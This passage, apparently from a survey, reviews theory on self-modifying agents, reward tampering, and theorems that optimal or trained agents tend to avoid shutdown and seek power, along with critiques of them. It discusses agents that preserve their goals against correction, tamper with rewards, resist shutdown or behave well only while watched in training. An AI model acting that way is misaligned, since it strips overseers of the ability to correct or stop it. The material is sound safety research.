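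The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with the constant 1. The hedonistic agent enters the command because 1 is the highest possible utility at each step. It then has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about staying switched on and keeping its new utility function. The ignorant agent thinks the command will not affect its play, so it is indifferent and might enter it by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its successor would play worse chess and judges this by its current utility function, so it does not enter the command.

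### Why a perfect maximiser loses nothing

By the theorem about realistic agents, if the initial policy π₁ is optimal, then every policy the agent later adopts also acts optimally by the initial utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the policy at step t is optimal but picks a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The agent could have taken the same action in the world and picked π₁ as its successor instead. Because the environment does not respond to the choice of successor, picking π₁ does better after that percept and no worse after any other. Every percept has some chance of occurring, so picking π₁ has a strictly higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the policy at step t was optimal.

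A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, as long as doing so doesn't lower its expected utility. Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but the same is true for ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers every optimal policy, however it chooses between equally good actions.

The result does not cover everything that might go wrong. The chess agent could leave its utility function alone and tamper with the program that reports who won. Everitt and colleagues also expect an agent that preserves its utility function to resist when its designers try to correct mistakes in it. If the designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned more, the agent would rather become one that no longer learns. It may also remove any random exploration the designers built in, since exploring usually lowers expected utility.

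The theorem assumes that an agent foresees the effects of a modification and judges them by its present utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats both as design choices. In one of its examples, a user can change what an agent gets rewarded for. An optimal agent that anticipates this avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, which its original reward function rewards. A designer could instead build an agent that ignores future changes to its reward function when it plans. Like the ignorant chess agent, it would then have no reason to prevent them.

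Whether rationality requires goal preservation is disputed. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it doesn't, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has a reason to pursue it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. The theorem still holds, because it concerns a machine that scores every choice, including the choice of a successor, by the function it has when it chooses. But the argument weakens the case for expecting every rational agent to work like that machine.

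### Nearly optimal at the start

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) keep the realistic agent and the rest of the model but drop the assumption that the agent is perfect. They consider four kinds of error: the agent may choose slightly worse actions than the best, or it may choose perfectly but with a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor.

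In the case of imperfect choice, the agent is epsilon-optimal at the start, meaning that its expected total utility at step 1 is within ε of the best attainable. Let δ be the average amount by which the agent, at step t, falls short of what it could still obtain from then on. The proof takes two lines:

1. The agent could have behaved the same way up to step t and optimally afterwards, which at step 1 would have been worth γ^(t−1)δ more, so γ^(t−1)δ ≤ ε.
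2. Nobody can lose more than there is to gain, so δ ≤ min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0, the loss is zero at every step, as in the theorem for perfect maximisers. With any positive ε, the bound on the loss grows exponentially until it reaches the maximum possible loss. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent starts at most 0.01 short of the best possible total of 100. The bound is about 0.027 at step 101 and 1.5 at step 501. By about step 917, the agent may have lost everything it could still have gained.

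Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can lose almost exactly this much. Suppose there are two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The agent passes control through a series of policies that take the good action for 917 steps and the worthless one from then on. Viewed from step 1, the agent loses 0.99⁹¹⁷ × 100, or just under 0.01, by taking the worthless action, so the initial policy is epsilon-optimal. Viewed from step 501, the loss is 1.5, even though the agent has taken only the good action so far, because the worthless actions that begin at step 918 are now closer.

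Dividing the agent's error ε by ten delays the total loss by only 229 steps. To guarantee a loss below 1 at step 10,000, ε would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. With heavier discounting, the total loss can come sooner. If γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can lose everything by step 67. As with the tolerance in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no positive error is small enough for every number of steps.

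The bound also averages over possible outcomes, so a rare event can cause a large loss much sooner. In a version of Tětek and colleagues' example, a warning light comes on after the first step with probability 0.0001. The agent adopts a successor that works perfectly if the light stays off and earns nothing if it comes on. The agent's expected loss at the start is only 0.0099, but if the light comes on, it loses 99 at once.

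These examples concern performance, but they also limit what we can infer about goals. Suppose the agent will get an offer at step t, with probability p, to change its goals, and that accepting would cost it L in the utility it could still obtain. Epsilon-optimality at the start guarantees that it will refuse only if

p × γ^(t−1) × L > ε.

For the chess robot in the first section, switching from full-time chess to split days lowered utility by 5 when γ was 0.9. If resisting loses no utility and the operator is certain to come, a robot with ε = 0.01 must resist an operator who comes during the first 59 days. From day 60 onward, accepting the change lowers utility by less than 0.01 as measured at the start, so the robot may accept or resist. It may also accept the change on the first day if the operator had less than one chance in 500 of coming then.

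A nearly optimal agent will therefore reliably avoid a change to its goals if the change is likely, soon and would lose it a lot of utility, but it may not avoid one that is unlikely or far off. This means a designer can't rely on the agent to keep good goals for long, and a critic can't infer from the theorem that it will resist having bad goals corrected years later.

### Perfect choices from imperfect knowledge

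An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong information is still an exact maximiser by its own standard, so it never adopts a successor that would do worse by that standard. The original theorem applies in full, and the agent will preserve its utility function exactly, including any mistakes in it. The ability to modify itself does not increase its worst possible loss, and the bound on that loss is the same at every step.

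If the agent's utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in total discounted utility. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 2 out of 100. The loss reaches this bound if the agent scores two actions at 0.99 when one is really worth 1 and the other 0.98, and always takes the worse one, losing 0.02 at every step. In a similar example with random errors, the agent loses 0.5 in total on average.

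A wrong belief can cost far more. Here ε is the largest error in the probability of any set of percepts at a single step, and the bound is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

For the same numbers, this bound on the loss is 99.5 out of a possible 100. The actual worst case may be milder, since Tětek and colleagues prove only that the bound is within a factor of two of it, but the loss in their example is still large. An agent earns 1 at each step until an accident happens and nothing afterwards. One action is safe and the other has a 2 per cent risk of an accident each time. The agent believes that both have a 1 per cent risk, so each probability is wrong by only 0.01. It may therefore take the dangerous action every time, in which case it obtains about 34 instead of 100. By step 101, the chance that it has avoided an accident is only 13 per cent. Even when the errors are random, a similar construction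 gives an expected loss of about 11.

The remaining error is impatience, which means using a discount factor γ lower than the correct one, γ*. Let k be the number of steps after which the agent gives utility half its original weight. When γ is close to 1, the worst loss is approximately

(2γ*^k − 1)/(1 − γ*).

Suppose the agent uses a discount factor of 0.99 when the correct one is 0.999, so that k is 69 and the most it can obtain is 1,000. It may have to choose between receiving 1 at each of the first 69 steps and nothing afterwards, and receiving nothing for 69 steps and 1 at every step after that. The agent values the two almost equally under its own discounting, but slightly prefers the early reward. Under the correct discounting, the early reward is worth about 67 and the late one about 933, so the agent loses about 867 by choosing the early reward.

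| Error | Size | Bound on the loss | Does the bound grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | 0.01 in total, measured at step 1 | 0.01 at step 1, 1.5 at step 501, 100 from step 918 | Yes |
| Wrong utility function | 0.01 at each step | 2 of 100 | No |
| Wrong belief | 0.01 at each step | 99.5 of 100 | No |
| Wrong discount factor | 0.99 instead of 0.999 | about 867 of 1,000 | No |

The sizes in the table are not comparable across rows, because 0.01 means something different in each. An error of 0.01 in total utility is tiny when the total is 100, but an error of that size in a probability can recur at every step. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for agents with imperfect knowledge than for agents that choose imperfectly. They are comparing the harm that self-modification adds, and an agent with a belief error of 0.01 may already be doing very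 badly at step 1.

The model also assumes that the agent always knows exactly which policy it is adopting, so it can be mistaken only about the environment. Everitt and colleagues name relaxing this assumption as an important next step. A program that rewrites its own code is quite likely to be wrong about what the new code will do, and neither paper bounds the resulting damage.

### Nearly optimal throughout

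How worrying the exponential bound is depends on what "nearly optimal" means. Tětek and colleagues informally describe a nearly optimal agent as one that is within ε of the best in any situation it could get into, but their theorem assumes near-optimality only at the start. If the agent were nearly optimal at every later step too, it could never be more than ε short of the best, and the loss would not grow.

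Economists had already drawn this distinction for games. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, point out that Radner's definition of a nearly optimal strategy discounts every gain back to the start of the game. A player can therefore pass up a large gain in the distant future and still count as nearly optimal. Their stricter definition measures the gain at the moment the player could secure it.

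In one example from Mailath and colleagues, a single player can stop or continue in each period. Continuing brings no loss, and stopping ends the game with a loss of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, a plan to stop in period 459 satisfies Radner's definition, because the loss discounted to the start of the game is less than 0.01. Under the stricter definition, the player must never stop. They also prove that in any finite game the two definitions give the same equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomising) once the tolerance is small enough.

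Nobody in that game modifies anything, so the effect doesn't require self-modification. A fixed policy that acts well for 917 steps and badly thereafter is as good at the start and as bad later as the series of policies that Tětek and colleagues describe. When they compare agents that can self-modify with agents that can't, they assume that those that can't will keep their initial guarantee at every step. This requires the further assumption that the agent chooses equally well in every situation, which doesn't follow from near-optimality at the start.

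The assumption is reasonable for some agents, such as a planner that looks 917 steps ahead and ignores everything beyond. If the planner can't modify itself, it makes a new 917-step plan at every step, and in the simple world with one good action and one worthless one, it acts well forever. If it can choose a successor, it is indifferent between one that works forever and one that works for 917 steps and then fails. If it picks the second, that single shortsighted choice replaces all the later choices that would have corrected it, because nothing will look ahead again and detect the approaching failure.

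The exponential loss is a worst case, and the theorem gives no reason to think that typical agents come near it. Tětek and colleagues suspect that losses would grow similarly under more realistic models of error, but they leave the probabilistic analysis to future work. The loss never exceeds ε by the agent's own discounted measure. If the people who built the agent care as little about the future as its discount factor implies, they have lost almost nothing. However, designers often use a discount factor because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, and in that case the people who depend on the agent at step 918 have good reason to object.

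### Correction and long series of changes

Both models keep the agent separate from its world, apart from the special actions that change its policy, and neither includes a person who can intervene. In Tětek and colleagues' example, an operator could easily prevent the failure by restoring the initial policy every 900 steps. The agent would have no reason to object, because the restored policy serves its present goal at least as well as the current one. A realistic agent does have reason to resist a change to its goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for altering an agent's goal so that the agent has no incentive to preserve it and accepts updates. The paper defines optimal behaviour for an agent that knows it will pursue the new goal after an update.

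Other recent work replaces the single guarantee at the start with a test of each modification. Passing every test doesn't ensure that the series of modifications is an improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers a program whose measured score is the number of tasks it solves within a time limit, while its true score also counts tasks it solves later. Suppose it initially solves 20 tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update speeds up one task enough to count and breaks another slow one. Over ten updates, the measured score rises every time, from 0 to 10, while the true score falls from 20 to 10. A longer time limit would reveal the loss. The decline happens because the test measures the wrong quantity, and it doesn't depend on discounting.

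Stronger conditions can keep the total error bounded. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) finds that changes which raise an agent's utility can destroy its ability to learn reliably from data. If the agent's capacity stays under a fixed cap and every change must pass a validation test, the guarantee of reliable learning does not depend on the number of changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) studies systems in which the language model stays fixed while its prompts, tools and surrounding code change. It gives conditions under which guaranteed gains accumulate over successive changes, but it needs a further condition to extend a guarantee about measured reward to the utility people want.

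*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) deals with errors in the tests themselves. If each of 500 useless changes has a 1 per cent chance of passing, at least one will almost certainly get through. The paper therefore allows the k-th change an error probability proportional to

1/(k log²(k + 1)).

These probabilities add up to a finite total however many changes there are, so the designer can set in advance the chance of ever accepting a bad one. Discounting, by contrast, lets an agent make larger mistakes the later they come. The drawback of the designer's scheme is that later changes need stronger evidence, and the system may keep rejecting them indefinitely.

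## Power-seeking theorems, optimal policies and trained policies

Whatever an agent's goal is, it will usually achieve less of it if somebody switches it off or takes away its resources. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would therefore pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Several researchers have tried to prove a version of this by counting the goals an agent might have and showing that most of them favour keeping options open. The first of these proofs assumed optimal agents, but the results depend little on that assumption and much more on how one counts the goals.

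### Power as average attainable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) begins with a Markov decision process without rewards. The states, actions and transition probabilities stay fixed while the reward function varies, so one can ask which actions are optimal for many reward functions.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is

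POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

where the average runs over reward functions R drawn from some distribution. V*(s) is the most that an agent starting in s could expect to collect if it acted optimally for R, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good stays in one state, so its power is 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can move at once to either of two states and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three such states, its power is 3/4.

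These numbers depend on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function in it gave reward only for being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore look for statements that hold for most ways of reassigning the rewards.

### Counting goals

Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or keep running and settle permanently in one of three other states. Its objective is to maximise its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four outcomes. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the robot should keep running in the other 18, or 75 per cent.

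The general theorem compares two actions. It applies if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, meaning that swapping the labels of some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. If a reward function makes the action with fewer options better, swapping its rewards in the same way makes the action with more options better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so the action with fewer options can never be better for a majority of the permutations of a reward function.

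This holds for any discount factor, but few environments contain exact copies. The condition is much easier to meet if the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, because then we need to compare only the places where it could end up. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who stays alive can end up in thousands of different ways, while one who walks straight into a ghost can end up in only one. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's normal score.

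The theorem about average reward covers only where the agent ends up. An optimal robot may walk through the middle of a room even though most reward functions do not favour standing there forever. Optimal policies also don't always seek power as the paper defines it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. This can happen because power is an average over goals. An option worth 0.9 for two goals in five and 0.3 for the rest has a higher average value than one always worth 0.5, but the second is better for most goals.

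Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. They conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

### Agents that make mistakes

Suppose the robot in the small case picks one of its two actions by coin toss 10 per cent of the time and otherwise acts optimally. It then keeps running in

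0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 50% = 72.5%

of cases. A robot that tossed the coin half the time would still keep running in 62.5 per cent of cases.

The risk of accidental shutdown accumulates over repeated choices. Suppose the robot faces the same choice 20 times and tosses the coin a tenth of the time. If its reward function favours running, it has a 5 per cent chance of shutting down by accident at each choice, and only a 36 per cent chance of still running at the end. Averaged over all the reward functions, the chance is 27 per cent, so most robots shut down even though most reward functions favour running.

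Whether the robot errs might instead depend on how much reward is at stake. Suppose each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot may choose any action whose best outcome is within 0.1 of the best available. This tolerance weakens the result by an amount that can be calculated. The robot has to keep running for about 65 per cent of reward functions, has to shut down for about 16 per cent, and may do either for the rest. With 999 other outcomes instead of three, an exact maximiser keeps running for 99.9 per cent of reward functions, but this robot is only certain to do so for about 90 per cent.

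Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a theorem for epsilon-optimal agents. Roughly, if an agent's errors can only slightly lower the power of a state, they cannot reverse a large difference in power between two states.

Ignorance can reverse which of two options gives an agent more power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with a left branch and a right branch. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, nearly all of an astronomical number of actions lead to the same final state, but one action leads to a second and another to a third. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent that cares about average reward has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that has learned by trial and error will almost certainly not have found the two rare actions,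 so its power on the right is only 1/2, and it gains power by going left. Similarly, some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, but we wouldn't say that someone buying a ticket has the power to win. We therefore need to know what an imperfect agent has learned about its environment to predict which options it will keep open.

### Retargeting instead of optimising

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and produces a decision. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if changing the parameter can shift its choices from the first set to the second.

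In one version of Pac-Man, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. If death has a utility of 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a utility maximiser chooses to die. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each utility function that favours death therefore has at least two permuted variants that favour a fruit, and a maximiser survives under four of the six permutations.

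The general condition is that whenever a parameter leads the procedure to choose from set A, n permutations of that parameter lead it to choose from set B. These permuted parameters must all be distinct and among those under consideration. If the condition holds, then among the permutations of any parameter, those that lead to B outnumber those that lead to A by at least n to 1.

The result requires little rationality from the agent, just as a market can be efficient with random traders. A player that always picks the outcome with the lowest utility also survives under four of the six permutations. A procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1 survives in five cases out of six. The result fails for a procedure that always chooses death, because no parameter can change its choice.

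The result depends on what the parameter is about. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five actions. Suppose that every action except climbing down the ladder leads to death. If the parameter assigns a reward to each action and the agent takes the one with the highest reward, it climbs down under only a fifth of the permutations. If the parameter instead rewards what the agent can see much later in the game, the agent climbs down under most permutations, because it can see far more if it stays alive. Turner and Tadepalli accept that retargetability over actions is less of a concern, though they think it is also less useful in practice.

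In the paper's account of training, retargetability is a property of the training process, while seeking power is a property of the policy it produces. Suppose the game rewards a player for the items it is holding at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any such reward, so changing the reward cannot retarget it to the rooms beyond. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key, and one of the other three contains a sword. If the key is worth more, the trained player may stay in the first room, and swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword.

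Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since people want methods that can teach many tasks. If so, sufficiently capable methods will produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward. This argument doesn't need the usual step from exact to approximate maximisation. But developers choose one setting for a purpose, so knowing what most settings produce isn't enough to predict what theirs will produce.

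### Goals that training leaves open

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to take the purpose of training into account. They assume that a trained agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

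One example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fitted both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. The agent can no longer reach any state from training, so permuting the rewards of the states it can reach doesn't affect whether a goal fits its training behaviour. Suppose the agent could keep returning to any of n states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these states turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on and still fits the training behaviour. With a high enough discount factor, at least n/(n + 1)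 of the compatible goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 75 per cent when n is three.

The true share can be much higher, because in this model an agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. Suppose the only alternative is to stay in one other state forever, with γ = 0.9. Staying is worth ten times that state's reward, so shutting down is better only if its reward is more than ten times as large. If both rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutting down is better only 5 per cent of the time.

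The same feature makes the result depend on the assumption that rewards are never negative. If both rewards are 0.5, staying is worth 5 and shutting down 0.5. If we subtract 1 from each reward, staying is worth −5 and shutting down −0.5, so the agent should shut down. In the earlier model, where a shut-down agent keeps receiving the reward for its final state, subtracting a constant doesn't change which option is best.

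The most important assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Krakovna and Kramar list it among the assumptions they would like future work to relax. The CoinRun results suggest that it is false as stated. The agent behaved as if it had learned one of two simple goals that are easy to describe in terms of the game, rather than an arbitrary list of rewards for unfamiliar positions. Which simple goals a network tends to learn depends on training, and cannot be determined by counting the compatible goals.

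### Which goals to count

Turner himself has examined more realistic reward functions. In an environment with a trillion states, designers reward a few features, such as points scored or resources held, rather than choosing a separate reward for each state. So most permutations of a reward function over states are ones no designer would write.

The choice of features can strengthen, weaken or remove the tendency. If one path leads only to a triangle, another leads to a circle and a star, and the reward depends only on the shape where the agent ends up, two thirds of the permutations favour the path with two shapes, however many places have each shape. But if the reward depends only on whether the robot in the small case is running, there are just two values to permute, and keeping running is better in half the cases instead of three quarters. Turner notes that a coarse description like this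 can reduce the odds from a thousand to one to even.

In the strategy game StarCraft, a designer might reward a player for the resources it holds at the end. If at least one resource counts positively, Turner expects training to produce a player that gathers that resource and tries to survive. If every resource counts negatively, he expects the player to throw its resources away and not try to survive. Predicting which behaviour training will produce would require knowing which rewards designers are likely to choose.

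The tendency for optimal policies to favour survival vanishes if utility may depend on every action as well as every observation. In a deterministic environment, each such utility function that favours survival has a counterpart that favours death equally strongly. Shah's function for the twitching robot depends on actions in this way. If utility may depend on the whole sequence of observations but not on the actions, the tendency is very strong, because a surviving agent can observe much more. If rewards are assigned to individual states, the strength of the tendency is in between. All three classes contain a utility function that fits the small case, so how often survival is optimal depends on which class the utility function is drawn from.

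### Rewards and learned goals

The usual argument also assumes that an agent trained on a reward will try to maximise it. Turner rejected this in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). As Turner and Tadepalli summarise his argument, reward changes a network's parameters during training and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but nothing ensures that it will try to get reward in those situations. Turner has since warned that treating a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal, as his own theorems often do, can seriously mislead people about how AI works.

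Turner had earlier defended the study of optimal policies in an online exchange with Ngo. Ngo held that we can learn nothing about real behaviour from optimal policies. He suggested that the optimal policy for human reproduction would probably involve being born with vast amounts of knowledge, which does not help us predict what people do. Turner answered that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on an optimal policy. But those proofs cover algorithms that keep a separate entry for every state, and both recognised that nobody uses these for difficult problems.

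Turner compared his models to a physicist's spherical cow, a simplification that one can correct later. Ngo replied that some simplifications describe a different phenomenon. An optimal policy that lists the best action for every state is more like a cheat sheet than a skill, though the two can look the same in a very simple environment. Norton's stretched ellipsoid, whose limit is misleading, is a similar case.

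Turner had a better argument, which does not assume optimality. If people can already see that most goals are easier for an agent to achieve if it isn't shut down, a more capable agent should be able to see it too. Ngo objected that the goals a network might learn are not distributed like the reward functions in the theorems. For instance, training might readily produce agents that follow rules of conduct but seldom produce agents that plan for distant outcomes.

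Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and that his own failure to listen had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about utility functions that an agent represents internally and uses to plan.

Ngo does not think that trained agents are therefore safe. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he co-wrote, argues for power-seeking without assuming optimal policies. It supposes that highly capable networks develop broad goals that people did not intend. Such a network would behave well in training because it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. The reward for behaving well would strengthen the unintended goals, and the network would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. How far deployed models behave like this has to be measured. The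 argument depends on a claim about what training produces, which is harder to establish than a theorem but applies directly to trained networks.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against the theorems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He first separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to conflate. The first is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. The second, which is stronger, is that many agents are likely to pursue power. The third, which is stronger still and which an argument for catastrophe requires, is that they are likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the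 law.

His first objection, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems concern agents that avoid shutdown, which is not the claim the argument needs. If an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, shutdown avoidance explains why people could not easily stop it, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources would help fill this gap, but the theorems do not prove it. Their definition of power-seeking also covers an agent that wants to be in the best possible position to save the whales.

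Thorstad also argues that the threat would be easy to remove. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the robot in the small case could enter a Dreamland of five states instead of shutting down, there would be eight possible outcomes. One of the five dream states would have the highest reward in 5/8, or 62.5 per cent, of the permutations. Giving up influence over the world would then be optimal for most reward functions, and the share for which carrying on is optimal would fall from 75 to 37.5 per cent.

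A defender of the theorems could accept this, in which case developers can make agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the dream states about equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If the five dream states can count as one, the defender has to explain why the three states outside Dreamland should count as three.

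Someone who wants an agent to build bridges or cure diseases gives it a goal that distinguishes between states of the outside world, and such a goal is unlikely to distinguish between numbers of imaginary sheep. The agent would then have no reason to choose Dreamland, so Dreamland would not be an easy technical fix. This explanation is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about what the agent's goals are about. The count comes out at 75 per cent because of that assumption, which the theorem cannot supply.

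Thorstad's most basic objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He imagines being able to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping is best under only 6 of the 24 permutations, so 75 per cent favour a crime. This doesn't mean that he was lucky to turn out as he did, or that having more crimes to choose from would have made him more likely to become a criminal. His upbringing did not pick his values by shuffling numbers among the outcomes. Likewise, if an AI system's values favour shutdown over harming people, the fact that most permutations of those values don't is no evidence that the system could easily have had one of those permutations instead.

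Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They said that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad's positive view is less secure than his criticism. He thinks that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. As evidence that language models are less prone to crude misunderstandings, he reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when somebody describes it, but not which goals would govern the actions of a more capable system. He also says that known cases of learned goals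 going wrong are far less severe than the argument requires, and that many involve very simple systems.

Krakovna and Kramar make the strongest version of the counting argument against Thorstad, applying permutations only to outcomes that training left open. Training can rule out some behaviour, as Thorstad's upbringing taught him not to rob old ladies, but it cannot cover every situation a powerful AI system might face. Thorstad expects a system that has learned about human values to apply them sensibly in new situations, while the theorem treats its goals there as a random draw. Neither assumption follows from the mathematics, and the disagreement is about how trained systems generalise.

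### What follows from ignorance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow takes a position between the two sides. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds, in formal work, that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options. But disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer others to interact with. An agent that tends to keep options available also need not tend to make them as certain as possible. Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power dangerously requires further assumptions about what they want.

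*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) offers the best general defence of a weaker claim. Tarsney agrees with Gallow and with earlier work by Thorstad that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof. He notes that the existing theorems assume either a particular kind of goal, usually a discounted sum of rewards, or a particular kind of environment. His own model is a decision tree in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of finitely many final outcomes. The model allows any utility function over the outcomes but requires the agent to maximise expected utility exactly.

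Tarsney also assumes that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any permutation of it. He uses this assumption to represent our ignorance of the agent's goals, not to describe how training distributes them. That answers part of Thorstad's last objection, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to favour one permutation over another. The answer weakens as we learn more about how the agent was made.

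Within this model, Tarsney shows that, under several definitions, power is a convergent instrumental goal to some degree. But he also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options. Suppose an agent has two options and there are five possible outcomes. One option guarantees it a choice between the first two outcomes. The other gives it a 60 per cent chance of choosing among all five and otherwise leaves it with the fifth. If the agent cares only about achieving one outcome, the gamble is better for three of the five outcomes it might want. If it cares only about avoiding one outcome, the gamble is never better, and it is worse if the agent wants to avoid the fifth. Someone who doesn't know which kind of goal the agent has can't say which option it is more likely to choose.

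Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. In this example, if the gamble were certain to give the agent a free choice among all five outcomes, it would be at least as good as the alternative for every utility function. If the chance were 99 per cent and utilities ran from 0 to 1, no agent could lose more than 0.01 in expected utility by taking the gamble, and many would gain far more. For an agent with only modest opportunities, the prediction depends on what the agent wants.

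## Agents that are part of the world they act on

In the power-seeking theorems, the states of the world and the probabilities of moving between them are fixed in advance, and an optimal agent acts as if it knew them. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal for general intelligence, starts without that knowledge and has to learn about its world from what it observes.

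Unlike AIXI, an ideal agent, any real machine has limited computing power and is part of the world it acts on. Faster computers reduce only the first of these differences.

### How AIXI chooses

At each step AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Every computer program that reads actions and prints percepts counts as a hypothesis about the world. AIXI then follows three rules:

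1. Give each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits, so that one extra bit halves the weight.
2. Discard every program whose output doesn't match the percepts so far.
3. Take the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs, assuming the best choice at every later step too.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write this as a single formula for the action at step k, where m is the last step:

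a_k = argmax Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each maximum is over the options for one of the agent's actions, and the sum after it is over the percepts that might follow. The final sum is over all programs that output the whole series of percepts when given the series of actions.

Here is a small invented case. A machine has a red and a blue button, and only two programs still fit what AIXI has seen. According to the first, which is 10 bits long, red pays 0.5 and blue pays nothing. According to the second, which is 12 bits long, red pays 0.5 and blue pays 1. The first has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With one press left, red is worth 0.5 and blue 0.2, so AIXI presses red. With ten presses left, pressing red every time is worth 5. Trying blue first reveals which program is right, and is worth

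0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 9 × 0.5 = 5.6

so AIXI tries blue. It explores when it expects the information to pay for itself.

The formula requires unlimited computation, since there are infinitely many programs and some never finish. It also assumes that the agent and the world are separate and interact only through actions and percepts. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and compare them to someone playing a video game. The player sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and nothing in the game can reach his brain. He can also hold in his head every game he might be playing, so he is in effect larger than the game.

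### How close a computer can come

No program can compute AIXI's choices exactly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, from 2016, uses a proof by contradiction.

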